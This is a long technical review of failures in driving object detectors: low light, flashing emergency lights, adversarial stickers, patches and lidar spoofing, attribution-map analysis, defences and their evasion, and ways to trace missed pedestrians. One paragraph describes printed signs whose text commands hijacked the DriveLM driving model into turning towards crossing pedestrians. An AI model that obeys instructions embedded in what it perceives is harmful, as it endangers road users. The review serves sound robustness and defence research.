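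These pairs could show how much darkness alone affects a detector, but Wang and colleagues used them to test programs that brighten images and reported no daytime scores. The table shows AP@50 for cars in the night images. One version of YOLOv11 was trained on everyday photographs, and the other was trained further on the test field's daytime images.

| | Everyday photographs | Plus daytime test field |
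|---|---|---|
| Original night image | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| Brightened by Retinexformer | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Brightened by SNR-Aware | 0.363 | 0.550 |

Extra training on daytime images nearly halved the score at night, which again suggests that the light is only part of the cause. By standard measures of image quality, Retinexformer brought the night images much closer to their daytime counterparts, but the first detector found fewer cars in them. An image that looks better to people may have lost details that the detector needs.

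The improvement to 0.550 with SNR-Aware is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues seem to have split each drive at random into training and test images. SNR-Aware may therefore have been trained on daytime images of the same parked cars from almost the same position, and could have partly reproduced the cars from those images. Testing on routes absent from the training data would rule this out. The dataset is also of little use for studying pedestrians or motion blur, because the only labelled objects are cars and the researchers chose the low speed partly to avoid blur.

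### Emergency lights at night

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested how flashing lights affect object detectors while keeping the scene almost the same. They wanted to understand 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. They put red and blue flashing lights on an ordinary car and filmed it with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 with them on. They then ran the detectors YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on the video.

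The detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. It fluctuated with the lights on, dipping below 0.4 for YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In one pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. The fluctuation also appeared in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a phone.

There is good evidence that the flashing caused it. In another recording, the scores of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times per second. A light sensor pointed at the flashing lights measured the same frequency. A gradual change during the recording, such as nightfall, would not have produced this rhythm.

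To separate the effect of the flashing lights from that of darkness, Feldman and colleagues filmed a car from five metres away as evening fell, with the lights on and off. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score fell from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in full darkness. With them off, the scores stayed high in the dark, so the large drop required both flashing lights and darkness. At that distance the car filled 42% of the picture, so the result doesn't show that darkness alone is harmless when detecting a small, distant pedestrian.

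With the lights on, the average score was highest at 10 metres. At 3 metres the lights saturated much of the image, and at 30 metres they hid the car. The scores were less stable with a longer exposure but more stable with a higher ISO, which is puzzling because both settings brighten the image. The two results would be consistent if the phone automatically shortened the exposure whenever the researchers raised the ISO, but the study doesn't report whether it did.

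Feldman and colleagues believe that flare lowers the score by changing the car's colours in the image. They base this on the colours in two frames. These show that the colours changed, but the detector may have responded to something else, such as lost edges. The researchers also recorded only the score for "car", so it is unclear whether the scores for other classes came closer to exceeding it.

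They also tested whether three trackers, including ByteTrack, would compensate for the dips. They concluded that the trackers did not, because the confidence curves looked the same with and without them. But a tracker is meant to keep following the car, not to raise its confidence score, so counting broken tracks would have been a better test.

The proposed remedy, Caracetamol, first removes flare from each frame with a generative model. It then runs a copy of the detector, given extra training on night images with artificial flashing lights, on the cleaned frame. The original detector still runs on the unaltered frame, and Caracetamol combines both sets of boxes. The table shows the car scores on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles for each original detector and for its retrained copy on the cleaned frames.

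| | Average score | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.23 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.73 → 0.53 |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.70 |

The improvement for YOLOv3 is large, and flare removal adds only about 5 milliseconds per frame. But Feldman and colleagues measured confidence rather than accuracy, and extra training could raise the scores of false boxes too. Caracetamol also keeps every box the original detector finds, so it can't remove false boxes and can add new ones.

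It is also uncertain how much of this applies to the Tesla crashes. The researchers used Tesla's camera but not its detector, and Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System* says they don't know whether any carmaker uses the detectors they tested. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

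### Measuring flicker over a video

The highest and lowest scores don't show how often a detector failed to detect the car. Suppose a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.3 produces these scores for a parked fire engine.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "truck" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Score for "car" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
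| Output | truck | truck | car | none | car | truck | truck | none | truck |

The label changes twice among the seven outputs, which form six consecutive pairs, so the flip rate is 2/6, or 0.33. For gaps, *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) defines a fragment error. It counts how often an object switches between detected and missed, f, and divides by the number of steps in a track of t frames, averaged over N tracks:

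E = (1/N) Σₖ fₖ / (tₖ − 1)

If any box on the fire engine counts as a detection, the status changes four times in eight steps, which gives a fragment error of 0.5. If only the label "truck" counts, the error is still 0.5, but the detector misses the fire engine in four frames instead of two. The first gap is then three frames long instead of one, too long for the two-frame rule in *Albireo* to bridge. Researchers should therefore report the length of the gaps as well as their number.

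The score for "truck" has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.085. Variance doesn't depend on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if these nine scores fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 as the truck drove away, even though the score would cross the threshold only once. The average change between frames does differ, at 0.35 for the flickering track and 0.10 for the steady decline. For a regular flash, the frequency analysis in *PaniCar* is even more informative.

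A low flicker score can also be misleading, because a detector that never finds an object has a fragment error of zero. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (2019) describes ways to measure short tracks, gaps and jitter in a box's position or size without hand-drawn labels. These measures leave out objects that the detector misses in every frame, so researchers should report recall as well.

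### Does the map shift or fade?

If attribution maps explain why scores fall in poor light, they should show either that the detector relies on the same parts of the pedestrian but gets less evidence from them, or that something else in the scene, such as a headlight, has become the main influence on the score. The table shows invented attributions for one pedestrian, with one map for daytime and two possible maps for night.

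| | Day | Night, faded | Night, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Coat | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Headlight | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

In the faded map, the legs still have 60% of the total highlighting, as they do by day. In the shifted map, the headlight has 88%. If software scales each map to its own brightest point, the faded map looks exactly like the daytime one. *Explaining YOLO* (2022), which applies Grad-CAM to street scenes, describes a detector that mistook part of a red poster for a truck. Scaled on its own, the map made the detector look confident. With one scale for the whole dataset, the highlighting was much weaker, in line with the detector's uncertainty.

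The evidence for a shift towards lights is thin. Loh and Chan write that bright light sources often drew their classifier's attention, but they illustrate this with only ten selected low-light pictures. In five of them the classifier was correct, even though its attention also covered the lights or objects they lit. The other five were errors in which the brightest areas dominated. The maps also show the strongest activation across all channels at each position, regardless of its effect on the label. The bright pictures showed different scenes, so we can't tell from the maps what the network would have highlighted in the same place by day.

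*Adaptive Offloading and Enhancement for Low-Light Video Analytics on Mobile Devices* (2024) compares maps for the same video frame before and after software brightens it. In one video, the highlighted region mainly shifted. Across frames, larger differences between the two maps tended to go with higher accuracy after brightening. This pattern is better evidence than the single video that the maps reflect something relevant to detection, but a single number for the difference doesn't show whether a map shifted or became stronger. Brightening also can't recreate what the camera would have recorded in daylight.

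*Nighttime Pedestrian Detection Based on Fore-Background Contrast Learning* (2024) uses feature maps to argue that a new detector focuses more on dimly lit pedestrians than an older one does. It compares two detectors at night rather than one detector in different light, and illustrates the difference in detections with three examples.

The DarkDriving pairs would allow a proper test for cars. Researchers could make ODAM maps for the same parked car by day and at night, starting from the candidate box closest to the car's true position so that cars the detector misses are included. Using one scale for all the maps, they could compare the total attribution and the shares that fall on the car, nearby lights and the road. Repeating the test separately for each of the 12 lighting conditions would show whether the maps shift only when a headlight faces the camera.

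## Experiments with adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. Researchers know exactly what they changed in such an input, whereas in experiments on darkness they often can't separate the effect of the light from that of the street or the camera. If a detector stops finding a pedestrian when they add a printed patch to the scene, the patch caused the miss, and a faithful explanation should show its influence.

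### Signs, patches and lidar points

Most attacks on driving perception try either to hide a real object or to create a false one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie et al., 2024) lists physical demonstrations from 2017 onwards in which stickers hid a traffic sign from a detector or a poster made it report a sign that wasn't there. People vary more in appearance than signs, but *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys and Van Ranst, 2019) showed that a person could avoid detection by holding a small printed board in front of their body. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes other attacks that put patterns on the road surface or the camera lens, or print or project them onto the vehicle ahead.

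Lidar attacks add false points or remove real ones, usually with a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) cites laser attacks from 2019 and 2020 and studies mirrors as another way to mislead a lidar. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) illustrates a removal attack in which injected noise obscures the points on pedestrians, effectively erasing them from the scan. The detector may then be working as intended on a false scan. An attribution map can't highlight missing points, so investigators would have to look for the cause in the sensor data.

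Some attacks do not change the detector's bounding boxes. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that striped patterns can make an obstacle seem nearer or farther than it is by misleading the software that estimates depth. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes signs with printed commands that misdirected DriveLM, a driving model that processes both images and text, in 81.8% of tests. In one example, the model chose to turn left although pedestrians were crossing. The researchers conclude that such text can override safety even when the model still recognizes the pedestrians. An explanation of what the model detected would therefore not reveal the fault.

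### From downloadable detectors to cars on sale

Adversarial patches still work on fairly recent detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches designed with one detector also worked on others, including Faster R-CNN and several versions of YOLO up to YOLOv9. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes road posters that make camera-based 3D detectors report false objects. The posters worked best at 9 to 10 metres. Closer up, the camera may not capture the whole poster, and farther away, the poster fills too little of the image. For the physical test, the researchers had to train a detector for their own camera, so the result doesn't show how a manufacturer's detector would respond.

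Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular commercial car models from 2023 and 2024 by driving them past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. To hide the signs from the cars' detection systems, they used stickers from three earlier attacks, each designed with two public detectors. They tested each of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker three times. The stickers failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research detectors. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car. The tests took place on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, so they don't cover night driving or normal speeds.

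One possible reason for the failures is that three of the four cars stored a sign once they had detected it. When the researchers showed a sign for a second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still displayed it at the right place. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect the sign. If the car has ten independent chances and the attack succeeds on each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that the car never detects the sign is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack that tries to make the car detect a false sign has to succeed only once, so with a probability of 0.1 on each of the ten chances, it works about 65% of the time.

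Memory can't explain the whole pattern, however. The stickers fooled only one car, which kept stop signs in memory, while the car that dropped them within 20 seconds resisted all six kinds of sticker. The cars' detectors probably also differed from those used to design the stickers. Memory would also hide label flicker from the driver, because a sign detected in one frame out of ten could still appear steadily on the display.

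### Patches that don't touch the object

A patch on a pedestrian's coat covers part of her, so a detector might miss her whatever the patch's pattern. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, avoided this problem by placing the patch in the top left corner of the image and using only images in which it didn't overlap the objects they wanted to hide from the detector. They made one patch for each object class, covering less than 6% of the image, and tested it on images they had not used to design it.

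The patches lowered the mAP of YOLOv2, an old one-stage detector, from 76.85% to 56.24% on everyday photographs. On street scenes from KITTI, average precision fell from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people. In a related experiment with a separate patch for each image, a plain white square and a square of random noise in the same corner had no such effect, so the patch's pattern caused the drop.

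Saha and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the detector's use of context, meaning the scene around an object. To reduce this, they changed the training. For each box, they added up the sizes of the slopes at every position of a layer inside the network:

βᵢⱼ = Σₖ |∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ|

The symbols mean the same as in Grad-CAM, with y as the box's class score. Training then rewarded the detector for having a large share of the total β inside the box. If 30% of the total lies outside, for example, slight changes to the surroundings can still affect the score.

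They also tried a cruder remedy, shrinking the filters in the later layers so that each position could use less of the image. They designed new patches for each version of the detector. The table shows the mAP.

| | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv2 | 76.85% | 56.24% |
| Trained with the gradient penalty | 76.09% | 64.84% |
| Smaller filters | 59.55% | 59.57% |

The smaller filters provide the clearest evidence that the patch works because the detector combines information from distant parts of the image. Once the detector could no longer do this, the patch had no effect, but the detector also became much worse at finding objects. The gradient penalty lowered average precision by less than one percentage point on average, though by five for potted plants. With the patch present, it raised average precision for people only from 65.20% to 67.05%, compared with a rise from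 60.26% to 68.83% for cars.

These experiments show that distant pixels can suppress a detection, but not that YOLOv2 normally uses a meaningful part of the scene, such as a crosswalk, to find pedestrians. Saha and colleagues also made attribution maps, using nearly the same method as ODAM later did, and found that the retrained detector used less of the surroundings. The detector's higher scores under attack are better evidence of this than the maps, because the training had penalized much the same gradients that the maps plot, so the highlighted areas would probably have shrunk in any case.

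### Does the map move to the patch?

There is little evidence from object detectors. *DOEPatch* (2023) uses Grad-CAM-style maps to examine person detectors before and after adding a patch. In one example, the detector mistook the patch for an object, and the highlighting moved to the patch. The paper reports that 60.92% of the regions in the target's map changed. Covering part of a person with plain cardboard would also change the map, so this figure would be more informative if compared with the change caused by an ordinary patch of the same size.

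Image classifiers give mixed results:

- *IAP* (2025) tested patches designed to be hard to notice. The map's brightest point was outside the patch in 53.7% of the attacked images for the classifier ResNet-50, and in more than 70% for every other network.
- *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) compared attacks on a traffic-sign classifier. A laser beam moved the highlighting to irrelevant regions, while a shadow mostly left it in place. With imitation wear and damage, the map stayed on the meaningful parts of the sign although the label was wrong.
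- In *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability* (2024), attacks reduced a classifier's accuracy from 89% to about 50%, but the numerical scores for its maps hardly changed.

Part of the disagreement may come from which output the map explains. Suppose a pedestrian's legs contribute 0.50 to her score and her coat 0.30, while a patch on a nearby wall contributes −0.60. The total is 0.20, below a confidence threshold of 0.30, so the detector misses her. Grad-CAM and ODAM discard negative values, so the map for "pedestrian" still highlights her legs and coat and leaves the patch blank. A map of the negative values would show the patch. If the patch instead makes the detector report a truck, the ordinary map for "truck" should highlight it.

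A saliency map that still highlights a pedestrian the detector missed can correctly show the evidence for the pedestrian without showing why the detector missed them.

### Which internal directions change

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) studied how attacks affect a network's concepts, the directions in its activation space that recur across images. They tested five image classifiers but no object detectors, using images from eight classes, including taxis and fire trucks. They used four attacks, each aimed at producing a particular wrong label. Three made small changes across the whole image, and the fourth added a patch.

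One study compared the activations for each image before and after an attack. The difference grew from layer to layer. In the last layers of two networks, the cosine similarity fell to nearly 0.2 for the two strongest attacks. When an attack caused a network to classify a fire truck as a taxi, the concept for the windshield highlighted different areas, and the concept for the bottom of the cabin fell from first to third in importance. A new concept appeared that the researchers could not interpret.

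They then isolated the change itself. If f(x) is the list of activations for the original image and δ is the alteration, the change is:

Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x)

Mikriukov and colleagues broke down the activation changes from each attack into three directions. Starting from the original activations, they moved gradually along one direction at a time and recorded the network's output. One or two of the three directions were usually enough to raise the score for the wrong label and lower the score for the right one, though more slowly than the full change did. Because the experiment changes the activations directly, it is stronger evidence than a correlation that these directions produce the attack's effect.

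When different attacks aimed at the same wrong label, at least one group of directions also pointed roughly the same way, although those from the patch were the most distinct. For one network, the researchers compared all the attacks that used small changes across the image to produce the label "taxi". Many of the directions were similar whether the original picture showed a vehicle, an animal or a piece of fruit, so the direction seems to depend mainly on the attacker's target label.

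It is uncertain whether this applies to missed detections. Mikriukov and colleagues set all negative changes to zero before looking for directions. If an attack lowers a leg channel from 5 to 1 and raises a taxi channel from 0 to 3, the analysis keeps the change of +3 but not the change of −4. The lost leg signal could matter more when a pedestrian disappears from the output. The researchers saw similar but weaker effects with another method that allows negative values. An attack that hides a pedestrian may also have no particular wrong label, so there may be no common direction to find.

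### Using explanations to flag attacks

If attacks change attribution maps, a program could use the maps to detect the attacks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, trained a classifier on images and their attribution maps to recognize attacked images. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020) looks for inconsistencies in the maps and acknowledges that it sometimes misses many attacks, because an attacked image keeps much of the original. *Jujutsu* (2021) tests the most densely highlighted region of the map by copying that part of the image into another image and checking whether the second image gets the same label. All three methods protect image classifiers.

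*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2024) uses gradient maps to defend detectors in cars against patches that make objects disappear. The paper points out that a gradient can start from any differentiable function of the model's output, not only a class score, which is useful when the attack has left no box to explain. *X-Detect* (2023), designed for shops, compares the detector's label with those of two interpretable detectors that process the scene differently, and raises an alarm if they disagree.

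*Connecting the Dots* (2020) uses the context that Saha and colleagues tried to suppress. It flags detections that don't fit the objects and regions around them. It generally works better in scenes with more objects, and would have little to compare if a pedestrian were alone on an empty road.

A high detection rate on known attacks doesn't show that a defence will work against attackers who design around it. Saha and colleagues trained a small network to recognize their patches, and it flagged 98.27% of the attacked images. When they designed new patches to fool both YOLOv2 and this network, it flagged only 5.54%. The new patches hid objects almost as well as the old ones, with an mAP of 57.66%. The network didn't use explanations, but defences that do need the same kind of test. *AD²* (2026), which detects attacks on end-to-end driving models, explicitly assumes that attackers don't know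 about the defence. It argues that adapting to it would require very precise acoustic or electromagnetic signals.

The 98.27% figure also does not measure false alarms, because it covers only attacked images. A car camera running at ten frames per second records 36,000 frames an hour, so false alarms on even 1% of ordinary frames would mean 360 an hour.

*ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs the detector on masked versions of the image and can certify that, for some objects, no patch of a given size and location would hide them, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee doesn't depend on recognizing the patch, but it holds only for the kinds of patch the certificate covers.

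### Attacks on the maps themselves

Attackers can also manipulate explanation maps, which is a serious objection to using the maps as alarms or evidence. *"Is your explanation stable?"* (2022) describes two such attacks on image classifiers. In one, a small change to the image leaves the predicted label correct but gives the map almost any shape the attacker wants. In the other, the attacker changes the predicted label and then adjusts the image until its map looks normal, which defeats alarms that rely on unusual maps. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that an attacker can manipulate maps without access to the network's internals.

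A developer can also manipulate the maps. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) discusses classifiers trained to produce misleading maps without affecting their decisions. Such training can exploit the fact that a label depends on the differences between class scores, while an ordinary map explains only one score. Suppose a network's raw outputs are 4 for pedestrian and 2 for bicycle, and training makes it add 10 to both whenever a certain corner of the image is visible. The outputs become 14 and 12, so the label stays the same, but the map for "pedestrian" may now highlight the corner. A map of the difference between the outputs would not, because the two additions cancel. DiffGradCAM uses this kind of contrast, and Piland and colleagues report that it resists the manipulation while matching Grad-CAM on ordinary networks.

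Smoothing can also be used to defend explanation maps against attack. *"Is your explanation stable?"* proposes smoothed maps, and *DANCE* (2020) reports that combining an image's map with the maps for altered copies of the image makes it less sensitive to three known attacks. These defences may also fail against attacks designed to overcome them, as blurring did in Saha and colleagues' experiments, although there it protected a detector rather than a map. Blurring the image raised YOLOv2's mAP under attack from 56.24% to 71.53%, but a patch designed to account for the blur reduced it to 53.25%.

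All these demonstrations of manipulated maps used classifiers. The closest evidence for detectors comes from training methods designed for other purposes. Odam-Train made a detector's maps more distinct, and the gradient penalty of Saha and colleagues concentrated a detector's gradients inside its boxes with little loss of accuracy. A developer could probably use similar training to make a detector's maps look reassuring. An investigator who received such a detector from a manufacturer could check a map by altering the highlighted region and seeing whether the score changed.

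### Attacks and ordinary misses

An attack can reveal a sensitivity that may rarely cause a detector to miss objects on ordinary roads. The white square and the random noise did not lower YOLOv2's score, which suggests that ordinary clutter in that corner wouldn't either. The attacker had to search for a pattern that lowered the score. Feldman and colleagues, by contrast, filmed emergency lights, which nobody designed to confuse a detector.

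Attacks and natural disturbances can also occur together. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested object detectors against patches designed for image classifiers, with and without natural noise. The table shows the mAP on everyday photographs.

| | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.88% | 33.62% | 20.89% |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69% | 33.41% | 15.87% |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87% | 47.49% | 34.70% |
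| YOLOv10 | 38.22% | 35.20% | 19.35% |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66% | 41.51% | 25.54% |

The patch alone had a small effect, while the patch combined with noise had a large one. But the comparison does not include noise alone. Natural corruptions alone caused similarly large drops in the older detectors that Michaelis and colleagues tested, so noise may account for most of the effect here.

The concept directions allow a more specific comparison. When a detector finds a pedestrian in one frame and misses her in the next, engineers could subtract the first frame's activations from the second's and compare the difference with the changes that a hiding patch produces. If both changes point in the same direction, an explanation of the attack may also apply to the missed detection. Otherwise, the attack has probably exposed a different weakness.

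Researchers can also use the attacker's search methods to look for natural failures. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) guides an image generator towards realistic scenes in which a detector fails. It then overlays a Grad-CAM map on each image and prompts GPT-4o to write a caption explaining the error. The captions are easy to read, but GPT-4o receives only the image, the map and some text about the detection, so its explanation is a guess.

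## Tracing a missed object to the component that failed

An engineer who can record a detector's candidate boxes and scores can find the step at which it missed a pedestrian. Without that access, the engineer can still compare the final boxes with the ground-truth boxes and describe the kind of error.

### Sorting errors by the final output

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, divide a detector's errors into six types, using only its output and the true boxes.

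| Error type | IoU with a true box | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | at least 0.5 | wrong |
| Localization | 0.1 to 0.5 | right |
| Both | 0.1 to 0.5 | wrong |
| Duplicate | at least 0.5 | right, but a higher-scoring box already matches the object |
| Background | below 0.1 | any |
| Missed | no classification or localization error accounts for the undetected object | none |

TIDE measures how much each type of error matters by correcting only the errors of that type and recalculating average precision. The separate gains don't sum to the gain from correcting the errors together. In one test with Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to also outline objects, removing every false positive would have raised mAP@50 by 15.9 points and removing every miss would have raised it by 17.8. Doing both would have raised it by 41.9 points, from 58.1 to 100.

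Missed objects were a large problem on Cityscapes, which contains many small objects and was the only driving dataset that Bolya and colleagues used. Some apparent errors come from the labels rather than the detector. On everyday photographs, faulty labels explained 30 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident localization errors and 50 of its 100 most confident background errors. Faulty labels can also create false misses. If someone labels a mannequin as a person, a detector that correctly ignores it is counted as missing a person.

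### Five ways to lose a pedestrian

Two pedestrians without any box near them both count as "missed" in TIDE, but the detector may have failed in different ways. It may never have proposed a box for one of them, while the classifier rejected a good box for the other. To distinguish such cases, Miller and colleagues record the boxes and scores inside the detector. For each missed object, their algorithm works backward from the end:

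1. If no refined box overlaps the object with an IoU of at least 0.5, go to step 4.
2. If one of the well-placed boxes scores at least 0.3 for the right class, the detector had found the object and then deleted the box in favour of a worse one. Miller and colleagues call this "classifier calibration", because the classifier gave the worse box a higher score.
3. Otherwise, if one of those boxes scores at least 0.3 for a wrong class, the classifier confused the object with another class. If none does, it took the object for background.
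4. If a proposal overlapped the object well enough before refinement, the box regressor moved it away. If none did, the proposal step failed.

Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian at the kerb. One proposal overlaps her with an IoU of 0.60, and refinement raises this to 0.68. The classifier gives the refined box 0.22 for "person" and 0.12 for "bicycle", the next-highest class. Every other candidate box has an IoU below 0.5 with her. The table starts from this case and changes one number at a time, except that the last row also keeps the change from the row above it.

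| | Proposal IoU | Refined IoU | "Person" | "Bicycle" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.12 | taken for background |
| Higher bicycle score | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.41 | confused with another class |
| Higher person score | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.12 | detected, or suppressed by a worse box |
| Worse refinement | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.12 | bad refinement |
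| Worse proposal as well | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.12 | no proposal |

If a well-placed box around a pedestrian has a person score of 0.45, the detector finds her unless non-maximum suppression deletes that box. This could happen if the box overlaps heavily with another that has a person score of 0.60 but an IoU of only 0.45 with her ground-truth box. The detector then keeps the second box, whose IoU is too low to count as a detection. In a crowd, the surviving box may instead be a correct one for the person beside her.

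### Why most misses look like classifier faults

Miller and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on the training images of COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. They then applied the algorithm to both detectors on COCO and on ExDark, a set of low-light photographs. The table shows each mechanism's share of the misses.

| | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
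|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proposal | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Bad refinement | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Taken for background | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Confused with another class | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Suppressed by a worse box | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |

On COCO, the last three rows add up to 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's. Miller and colleagues attribute all these misses to the classifier, including those where non-maximum suppression deleted the box.

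Under TIDE's categories, about 40% of each detector's misses on COCO involved a localization error, with or without a wrong label, but bad refinement caused at most 2.5% of misses. Most of these localization errors were classifier faults. When the output contains a badly placed box, the detector often also had a better-placed one but scored it too low. Improving the box regressor in response to TIDE's result would therefore probably prevent few misses.

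However, part of the result follows from how the algorithm works. It rules out the proposal and refinement steps as the cause of a miss if even one box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the object. RetinaNet considers so many candidate boxes that at least one usually reaches that threshold, so the algorithm attributes the miss to the classifier. Faster R-CNN passes far fewer boxes to its later steps, so its proposal step has more opportunity to fail.

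The paper also gives two miss rates for the same version of Faster R-CNN on COCO, 28.8% (10,464 of 36,335 objects) in one table and 30.0% in another. It doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the main findings.

### Does darkness cause more confusion between classes?

Faster R-CNN confused the object with another class in 23.0% of its misses on ExDark, compared with 12.2% on COCO. It missed 28.4% of all objects in ExDark, which was no higher than its miss rate on COCO. It missed about 6.5% of all objects in ExDark through confusion, compared with less than 4% in COCO.

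This would fit with darkness bringing class scores closer together, but the datasets differ in more than lighting. ExDark has 12 classes and COCO has 80. Several of ExDark's classes resemble one another, such as cars and buses, bottles and cups, or bicycles and motorbikes, which could cause more confusion in any light. ExDark also averages 3.2 labelled objects per image, while COCO averages 7.3. If the objects in ExDark tend to be larger, that could explain why the proposal step missed fewer of them.

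Miller and colleagues call the differences between the two datasets slight. They suggest that the mechanisms are similar because both datasets consist of internet pictures with similar biases in composition and content. This may explain the similarities, but not why confusion between classes was nearly twice as common among the misses on ExDark. Running the algorithm on the DarkDriving pairs would be a better test because they show the same parked cars by day and at night.

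The mechanisms differed much more in two sets of images that robots collected. In one, a person rotated books, bottles and cups in front of a humanoid robot. The share of misses due to confusion was 44.2 percentage points higher than on COCO for Faster R-CNN and 54.6 points higher for RetinaNet. Miller and colleagues infer that the training images lacked such unusual views, but they didn't test this by adding some to the training images.

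The other dataset came from robots searching tunnels for objects such as backpacks and fire extinguishers. The classifier labeled the object as background in 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. The researchers trained these detectors on their own images rather than on COCO, so the difference may be due to the training as well as the tunnel setting. None of the four datasets comes from driving, and the results vary too much to predict which mechanism is most common there.

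### Objects that only one detector misses

*Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) compares two detectors object by object. It sorts the ground-truth objects by whether both detectors, only one or neither finds them, and labels each miss with a TIDE error type. For objects that both detectors miss, a table shows whether they made the same type of error.

In one comparison on COCO, Mask R-CNN had a slightly higher mAP and much better recall with a convolutional backbone than with a transformer backbone, but the transformer version still found some objects that the convolutional version missed. Those images must have contained enough information to detect the objects, so poor visibility can't fully explain the misses.

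Theodoridis and colleagues use these groups to select cases for ODAM, which maps the evidence for a single box. COCO's validation set has about 37,000 labelled objects, and a detector may output more than 100,000 boxes for it, too many to examine by hand. When only one detector finds an object, researchers can compare a success directly with a failure. The paper gives one example of this, so it doesn't show whether the maps usually differ in an informative way.

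In a second experiment, the researchers compared one detector's results on the original photographs with its results on noisy copies. The noise caused many misses, but to their surprise, the detector also found some objects it had missed in the originals. One possible reason is that noise shifts the boxes slightly, which can raise a box's IoU from just below 0.5 to just above it.

Their method doesn't identify the component at fault, but engineers could combine it with Miller and colleagues' algorithm. When only one version of Mask R-CNN found an object, they could trace the miss through the other version. If most of these misses came from the proposal step, for example, the engineers would know to compare that step in the two networks.

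### Comparisons on driving data

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares a camera detector with a lidar detector on nuScenes. The table shows which of the two found each object.

| | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
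| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |

The scoring may partly explain the high figures for pedestrians. Cao and colleagues counted an object as detected only if the predicted and true boxes, viewed from above, had an IoU above 0.3. If a pedestrian's box is 70 centimetres square, an error of 38 centimetres along one side counts as a miss, whereas the box for a car 4.5 metres long could be 2.4 metres too far forward before it was missed. Some of the pedestrians recorded as found by neither detector may therefore have been detected, but with boxes slightly out of place.

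Cao and colleagues treated the detectors as black boxes and looked for properties of the objects that predict a miss. Of the objects within 10 metres, 5.2% were missed by both detectors, compared with 58.3% of those beyond 50 metres. Distance helps predict a miss, but a detector may miss two equally distant pedestrians for different reasons.

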